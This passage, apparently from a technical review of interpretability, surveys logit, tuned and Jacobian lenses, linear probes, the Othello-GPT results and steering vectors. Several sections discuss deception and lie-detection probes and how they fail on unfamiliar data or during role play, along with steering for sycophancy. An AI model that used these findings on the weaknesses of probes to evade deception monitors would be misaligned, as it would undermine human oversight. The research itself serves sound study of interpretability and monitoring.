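The vector $b_{\ell}$ represents the average of what the later layers would add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_{\ell}$ corrects for changes of coordinates, such as the rotation above. Belrose and colleagues kept the model and its unembedding fixed, initialised each map to the identity, and trained it for 250 steps to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution.

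The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens in all the model families Belrose and colleagues tested. It also gave more useful estimates of how many layers a model needs for a given example. They recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing and compared it with the point in training when Pythia 12B had settled on its answer. The two should be positively correlated if harder examples take both more layers and more training. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation rose from −0.34 with the logit lens to 0.59 with the tuned lens, but on one test of logical inference it fell from 0.35 to 0.16.

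The method does not depend on attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures with residual connections. The tuned lenses again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. In Mamba, the earliest layers decoded to the input token, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also shares the matrix, and nostalgebraist found that its early layers almost never looked like the input.

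### Does a trained lens read the answer or predict it?

A trained lens can show an answer before the model has retrieved it. Suppose a middle layer has identified a country as France, and a later layer will look up its capital. The trained map can learn to turn the direction for France into "Paris", so the lens shows "Paris" at the middle layer.

A related worry is that trained probes can learn a task themselves instead of revealing what the model has learned. Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the lens to match the model's own final distribution, not the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't. This is a good answer to whether the lens shows what the model has learned, but it doesn't settle when the model computes it. The model arrives at "Paris" by the last layer, and training rewards the lens for showing it as early as possible.

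Belrose et al. also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They first found the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the residual stream's component along it with its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model itself and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

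In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the residual stream's components along the ten most influential directions with values from other text, then checked whether the lens's probabilities shifted in the same way as the model's. Agreement increased with depth and was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests rule out a lens that relies on directions the model doesn't use. However, the direction for France would pass both, since the model does use it to produce "Paris".

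### Shortcuts and exit heads

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) took a simpler approach in *Jump to Conclusions*, using linear regression to predict the stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one, position by position. They compared this with leaving the vector unchanged, as the logit lens does. They fitted the linear maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 others.

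In the early layers of a 48-layer GPT-2, the regression's top token matched the model's own 28% to 45% of the time. It beat the unchanged vector by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. The difference was larger in BERT, where the unchanged vectors from the first ten layers were almost never right. These maps process each position separately and can't bring in information from other words, so their correct predictions must come from what the vector already contains and from regularities learned from the training sentences.

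In one of their BERT examples, the input was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a masked word, and the full model's top guesses were months, starting with "september". At layer 12 of 24, decoding the unchanged vector gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while applying the regression first gave "2009" and "2008". The regression thus identified the missing word as a date, but not as a month.

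Salfati trained more flexible readouts, called exit heads, for Mistral 7B. Each exit head has its own norm and unembedding matrix, which start as copies of the model's final ones, so before training it is the logit lens. Salfati trained the heads for 500 steps on about 8,000 tokens and counted how often their top token matched the full model's.

| Exit after block | Untrained head | Trained head |
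|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

The untrained head's low agreement at block 15 understates what the stream contains there. Salfati concludes that the information needed for the prediction is present but encoded differently from the input the final head was trained on. With 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 866,000 tokens, agreement reached between 35% and 53% across three models, so the limit of about 30% was partly due to a lack of training data.

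The trained heads were often confident when they were wrong. Salfati stopped the model at the first head whose top token had at least 95% probability. This saved only 6.4% of the computation but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6. A confident readout from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the final layer will predict the same token.

### The Jacobian lens

The most direct test of what these lenses reveal comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a new method, the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian of the final stream with respect to an earlier one is the matrix of derivatives, which describes the effect of a very small change. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on the current position and all later ones:

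$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,N(J_{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

They assembled six sets of prompts on which Claude models must work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color" at first, then "Mars" and finally the answer, "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in its list, if at all. This failure of the tuned lens is what we would expect if the objection to trained maps is correct.

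The Jacobian lens ranked the hidden concepts highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Through most of the network, however, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token and the Jacobian lens was worst. So a lens's low perplexity does not show that it reveals the intermediate steps of a computation.

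Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing its constant vector made its output almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's whole advantage in those layers came from the constant, which is the same for every input. When a token appears in the output because of this constant, the model cannot be using that token, since it isn't in the activation.

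Even when a lens shows the right concept, the model may compute with a different direction for that concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the hidden concept from the residual stream. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. Swapping one concept for another along these directions gave the same ranking. So when the logit lens shows "Mars", its direction for Mars may only partly overlap with the one that later layers use.

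### Why derivatives and regressions differ

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, suggests that the tuned lens gives poor results because a regression learns which final states usually follow from an activation, and this includes the results of later computation. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off new steps of computation.

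For example, suppose a coordinate $c$ is 1 when the text mentions Michael Jordan and 0 otherwise, and a later layer writes "basketball" if $c$ is above 0.5. A regression gives "basketball" a slope of 1 on $c$, so a lens based on it shows the word before the later layer writes it. The derivative is 0 at both values of $c$, so the Jacobian lens doesn't show the word early. But if the later layer wrote $c$ times the "basketball" direction, the derivative would be 1, and the Jacobian lens would show the word early too.

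According to the review, most of the measured gap between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens also comes from including later positions. Versions of the Jacobian lens that considered only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens, although Gurnee and colleagues found them more useful in earlier layers. For example, "basketball" rarely comes directly after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear later in the text. Some of the logit lens's failures may therefore be due less to coordinates than to considering only the next token.

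The reviewer replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. For example, the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it showed the concept of blackmail as the fragment "black". On some of the Qwen prompts, editing along the direction for the answer worked about as well as editing along the direction for the intermediate concept. In such cases, a readout of "France" before "Paris" might reflect a general direction for French things rather than a separate step of reasoning.

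### Decoding relations with one affine map

Averaged Jacobians had an earlier use, in decoding facts about a particular subject. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single affine map could replace the computation from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" in the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", and do the same for every other musician. Let $s$ be the stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $o$ the final stream from which the model predicts the object. The approximation is

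$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

where $W$ is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the relation, and $b$ is the average of what $W s$ leaves unexplained in them. The factor $\beta$, which is greater than 1, corrects for the fact that $W$ underestimates the size of the changes. They tested the map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same first token as the full model. Causality is how often an edit to $s$, calculated by inverting $W$, makes the model give the object that belongs to a different subject.

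They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. Applying the logit lens to $s$ and adding a fixed offset, as in the king and queen example, both did much worse. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method was faithful more than 6% of the time. The test included only companies whose CEO GPT-J named correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain this result.

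Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked these differences to the training data. They counted how often the subjects and objects of about 25 factual relations appeared together in the text that OLMo models had seen at eight stages of training. A relation's average count correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's.

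| Model | Average co-occurrences above which mean causality exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, the threshold applied at every stage of training, so a relation that was frequent enough could have a good linear map very early. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time. Causality was only 44%, so the model must retrieve many of these facts in a way that a single affine map does not capture. These findings are correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data to test whether frequency itself makes the difference.

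Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide range of faithfulness in the newer OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for countries and their capitals but 7.5% for people and their fathers. They then built a version of the Jacobian lens from prompts that mention no particular relation, such as "France is known for", and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer for each relation. This score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations.

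They conclude that linear decoding depends largely on what the subject's representation already contains, and less on the relation itself. This fits the role of frequency, since repeatedly pairing a subject with an attribute in the training text may make the attribute part of the subject's representation. The number of possible answers also matters. Maps for a name's gender were more faithful than the lens predicted, because there are only two answers to choose from. Maps for fathers and mothers were less faithful than predicted.

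Scoring only the first token can also inflate faithfulness. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced that token would match the model 59% of the time.

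## What linear probes show

The logit lens and related methods translate activations into tokens, while a linear probe can test for any feature that a researcher has labels for, such as the contents of a square on a game board or the truth of a statement. Probing is the most direct test of linear decodability, and much of the best-known evidence for linear representations comes from it. But a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model computes.

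### Training a probe

The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs and records the residual stream $x$ at one layer and position. For a yes-or-no feature, the usual probe is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of "yes" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $c$ to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights, and leaves the model unchanged. For a numerical feature such as latitude, researchers use linear regression with a similar penalty. Researchers score the probe on examples held out from training. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical setup, training a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the data and testing it on the other 20%. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a simpler probe, the mass-mean probe, among several methods for detecting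 deception. Its weights are the average activation for one class minus the average for the other.

A probe could also be a neural network, which would find features that a weighted sum misses. But a neural network could compute those features itself, which a linear probe is much less able to do. If the activations preserve the input tokens, a powerful enough probe can recover them and work out the feature from scratch, and its success then reflects the probe's computation rather than the model's.

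### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe has to memorise the tags word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

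| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was more accurate than the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one, so the MLP's high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one, can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first.

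Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that turns the probing task into a prompt. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags. Each tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word contain what a probe needs to predict the tag.

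A control is most useful when it preserves a shortcut that the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so control probes can still use position. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

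### Othello

The best-known dispute over a linear probe concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares played and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

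Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe's labels from the disc's colour to whether the disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

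| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose some readout $am + bt + c$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one:

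$$\text{black: } a + b + c > 0, \quad -a - b + c > 0 \qquad \text{white: } a - b + c < 0, \quad -a + b + c < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities for black gives $2c > 0$, and adding the two for white gives $2c < 0$. These contradict each other, so no linear readout of ownership and turn can give the colour, even if the model represents both perfectly.

This also explains the linear probe's 75% accuracy. About 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed disc colours at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe was therefore probably learning almost nothing about colour.

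In an earlier blog post, *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, Nanda describes how the pattern was discovered. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 the player's own. Linear colour probes trained only on odd moves or only on even moves were nearly perfect, but their directions were almost exactly opposite. A single linear probe for colour can't work on all moves because the direction reverses every turn. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe extracted ownership and turn and then computed their exclusive-or itself, the kind of extra computation that linear probes are meant to avoid.

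To check that the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 positions. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" vector for its square to the residual stream at several layers. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.72 errors per position to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts activations by gradient descent on the nonlinear probe, left 0.12. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. In this model, the same feature can therefore be both decoded and changed linearly, although the edits worked only when they covered enough layers.

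Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found further support in seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello and, without using board labels, learned linear maps between the hidden states of different models. The maps matched these states with up to 99% accuracy.

The Othello case shows that a linear probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong feature. The rules treat both players alike, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting legal moves than "black" and "white", though the colors are the obvious categories for someone looking at the board. Nanda and colleagues call this mistake "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a neuron that stores the square of a distance. This could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance,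 and the second may be more natural if the network is computing gravity.

Researchers can keep redefining a feature until a linear probe succeeds, which makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute. The hypothesis has independent support in the Othello case. According to Nanda's post, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, and the new labels also worked for editing the model. But the hypothesis does fail for some features. Lee and colleagues list examples such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

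### Decodable but not used

A probe can recover information from a model whether or not the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives an example from smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes recovered the board from a version with one layer and one attention head about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model. The one-layer model also predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. But interventions showed that it did not use the decoded board to choose its next move, while a four-layer version did.

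Even the full-sized model does not seem to rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. Editing the board still changed the moves in these late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the full board.

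A probe's weights also need not point along the direction in which the model writes the feature. Suppose the stream is $x = (y + n,\ n)$, where $y$ is the feature and $n$ is unrelated. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly because they subtract $n$. But increasing $y$ moves the stream along $(1, 0)$, whereas adding $w$ would also lower the unrelated second coordinate. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue more generally that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of $d$ numbers. If we change the coordinates of the stream by a matrix $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ must become $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$ to give the same reading.

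### Places, dates and word associations

Linear probes can recover geographic and historical information from the activations of language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.79 to 0.84. Nonlinear probes performed only slightly better. Gurnee and Tegmark described these representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

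Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asks how much of this a probe could get from word associations alone. Places in the same region tend to appear in text with the same languages, institutions and neighbouring towns. Static word vectors, like those in the king and queen example, record such associations without processing the input in context. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors for each name and fitted the same kind of probe to the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, using the original training and test split.

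A second baseline used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so people or places that share a name have separate vectors. The table covers the test items that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude ($R^2$) | Median error | Year of death ($R^2$) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
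| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama on year of death. The comparison is uneven, because the article vectors already identify the right person or place, which a transformer has to infer from the name. Pythia's median error on places is also about half that of the article vectors, a difference not visible in $R^2$.

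Barenholtz then found that predicting every place to be at the average coordinates of its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the score for any of the models. A probe can thus score very well by identifying countries, without anything like a map. Within countries, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. Within centuries, no representation ordered people by year of death with a correlation above 0.14.

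In another control, Barenholtz subtracted from Llama's activations everything a linear map could predict from the static vectors. This removed at most a third of the variance, but the $R^2$ for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions had almost no effect.

Every method failed when a whole continent was held out at a time, with all $R^2$ values below zero. This test is demanding because a probe trained without the Americas must predict longitudes outside its training range. When whole historical periods were held out instead, the transformers kept a small advantage, with an $R^2$ of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, while the static vectors were again below zero.

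One result suggests that Llama's activations contain information about where places are within a country, not only which country they are in. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, its predictions had correlations of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude, higher than the original probe's. Also removing the finer structure shared with the static vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe may have missed some of this detail because differences between countries dominate its training error.

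The same baseline affects claims about internal states. Static vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. In 41% to 51% of cases, they also identified which of 12 emotions a story described. The instructions for writing the stories had banned the emotion word and its synonyms, but this did not remove the vocabulary that usually accompanies them.

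These findings weaken the inference from a successful probe to an internal model of the world, but the coordinates are still linearly decodable from the activations. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models, and notes that the baseline cannot address interventions like those on Othello-GPT.

### Probes on new data

A probe that has found the intended feature should also work on data from a different source. Until it is tested on such data, a mismatch between the label and the feature can go unnoticed. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using a separate dataset of questions for each. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. After the researchers removed everything that could be linearly predicted from the dataset, the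 number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

The result is less decisive than the title suggests because each dataset contained only one type of reasoning, so removing information about the dataset necessarily also removed the label. The experiment shows that this common design can't separate reasoning from format, but not that the model represents all three types alike. Sahoo and colleagues also tried steering the model from one type to another. The steering vector recovered 40.0% accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for random vectors of the same size, and 5 of the 20 random vectors did at least as well.

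Probes for deception can also fail on data unlike their training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. Four scored above 0.95 on a new dataset, AI Liar, but the best score on another, Roleplaying, was 0.706. The training data and AI Liar both pair identical answers with different system prompts, so the context alone determines whether an answer is deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the content of the answer does. An earlier probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B had scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, so the failure does not occur with every model and training set.

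Changing only the subject matter between training and testing is a weaker test of a probe. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on one of geography, science and history and tested it on the other two. But all the lies came from the same role-play template and all the honest answers from short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers also differ on what such probes should detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight linear probes for truth, lies and deception, which differ most in their training data. It points out that many "deception" probes are effectively trained on lies.

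Even a direction that works on new questions can reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. With no prior conversation, a probe cleanly separated the two on questions left out of its training. After the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones.

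The first probe might have measured which answer the model was expected to give rather than which answer was factual. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify factual answers in either setting. They then replayed one conversation in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the powers of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The second probe kept working on general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed too, and its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero.

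In a scripted debate about whether the model was conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the model played each side. Two science fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues see this as evidence of role play rather than changed beliefs, with the representations adapting to the part the model is playing. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

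A property is linearly decodable if the same weights can read it out across inputs, so the probe's factuality direction meets this requirement only in a limited range of contexts. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

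## Steering vectors as a test of linearity

Those opposite effects are evidence against linear intervention, which requires a fixed vector to have a predictable effect in every context. Steering tests this claim most directly because it changes the activations, whereas a probe only reads them.

### Building a steering vector

The standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a preference for immediate rewards as an example. A multiple-choice prompt offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars now. One text in the pair ends the prompt with B, the impatient answer, and the other with A.

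1. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the answer letter, giving $a^+$ for the impatient answer and $a^-$ for the patient one.
2. Subtract $a^-$ from $a^+$. The two texts are identical up to the letter, so the difference reflects only the choice of answer and the letter itself.
3. Average the differences over $n$ pairs. If the impatient answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the effect of the letter largely cancels.

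$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^+ - a_i^-\big)$$

4. While the model generates text, add $\alpha v$ to the stream after layer $\ell$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, or dose.

The vector $v$ is also the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, so another name for the method is "difference of means". Researchers usually choose the layer and the strength by trial and error, and middle layers often work best. Braun used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, with a strength of 1. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

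The first results were encouraging. In 2023, Turner and colleagues made a vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" minus "Hate", and used it to shift the sentiment of a model's text. A year later, Panickssery and colleagues introduced CAA, which averages over hundreds of pairs, and used it to steer Llama 2 Chat models on behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Also in 2024, Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers turned up a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls such demonstrations compelling but qualitative. They show that an edit can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

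### Four predictions

Let $F$ map the stream at the steered layer to the final stream, and let $w$ be the unembedding row for the target answer minus the row for the opposite answer. With the final norm frozen and its factors absorbed into $w$, the difference between the two logits is $w \cdot F(x)$. Linear propagation means that $F(x + \alpha v) \approx F(x) + \alpha Tv$, so steering changes the logit difference by

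$$w \cdot F(x + \alpha v) - w \cdot F(x) \approx \alpha\,(w \cdot Tv)$$

Three predictions follow. The effect is proportional to the dose $\alpha$. It is the same in every context, because $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If we also add a second vector $\beta u$, the total effect is $\alpha\,(w \cdot Tv) + \beta\,(w \cdot Tu)$.

The fourth prediction is that unrelated behaviour stays the same. If $w'$ is the readout for some other behaviour, steering changes that behaviour by $\alpha\,(w' \cdot Tv)$, which is zero only if $Tv$ is at right angles to $w'$. Linear propagation doesn't guarantee this. Linear intervention includes the further assumption that the vector changes only one feature.

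### Effects in proportion to the dose

The first prediction is about logits, but most studies measure probabilities or use another language model to rate the text. Probabilities and ratings can follow very different curves even if the logits change linearly with $\alpha$. Suppose a model chooses between "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with logits of 2, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha - 3$.

| Dose $\alpha$ | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
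|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 88% |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls back to where it started, because the logit of "ecstatic" grows twice as fast.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified model whose logits are exactly linear in steering strength. They proved that as the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines, while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. They tested the theory on 11 language models with steering vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy and depression. Individual tokens showed the predicted peaks. The share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text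 degenerated.

Proportionality must fail at very large doses in any transformer with a final norm. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $x + \alpha v$ approaches that of $v$, and every later sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, so its output stays bounded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits approach $W_U N(v)$ for any prompt. At a dose of 200, the most likely next tokens for the "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter".

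Measured dose-response curves are consistent with this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for five moral concerns. The responses were nearly linear for care, fairness and sanctity, with an $R^2$ above 0.97, and nearly flat for authority and loyalty. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and found that trait expression typically peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined.

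The average output can rise in a straight line with steering strength even when the outputs for individual inputs do not change in proportion to it. On an activation plateau, the output barely changes until the steering strength crosses a threshold. If the thresholds of different inputs are spread evenly over the range of strengths tested, the share of inputs past their threshold rises in a straight line, even though each input's output jumps. Testing proportionality therefore requires plotting logits against steering strength separately for each input.

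The linear model also predicts how large the effect will be, since the slope is $w \cdot Tv$. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes the simplest assumption about $T$, that later layers pass the vector on unchanged. The vector's effect then depends on what it decodes to through the final norm and unembedding. For 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the paper measured how well this readout recovered the concept from the activations. The score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Steering had no effect on concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output. Scores from a small model also predicted which concepts a larger one would respond to. This crude approximation is therefore good enough to rank concepts, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether it predicts the size of each effect correctly.

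### The same effect in every context

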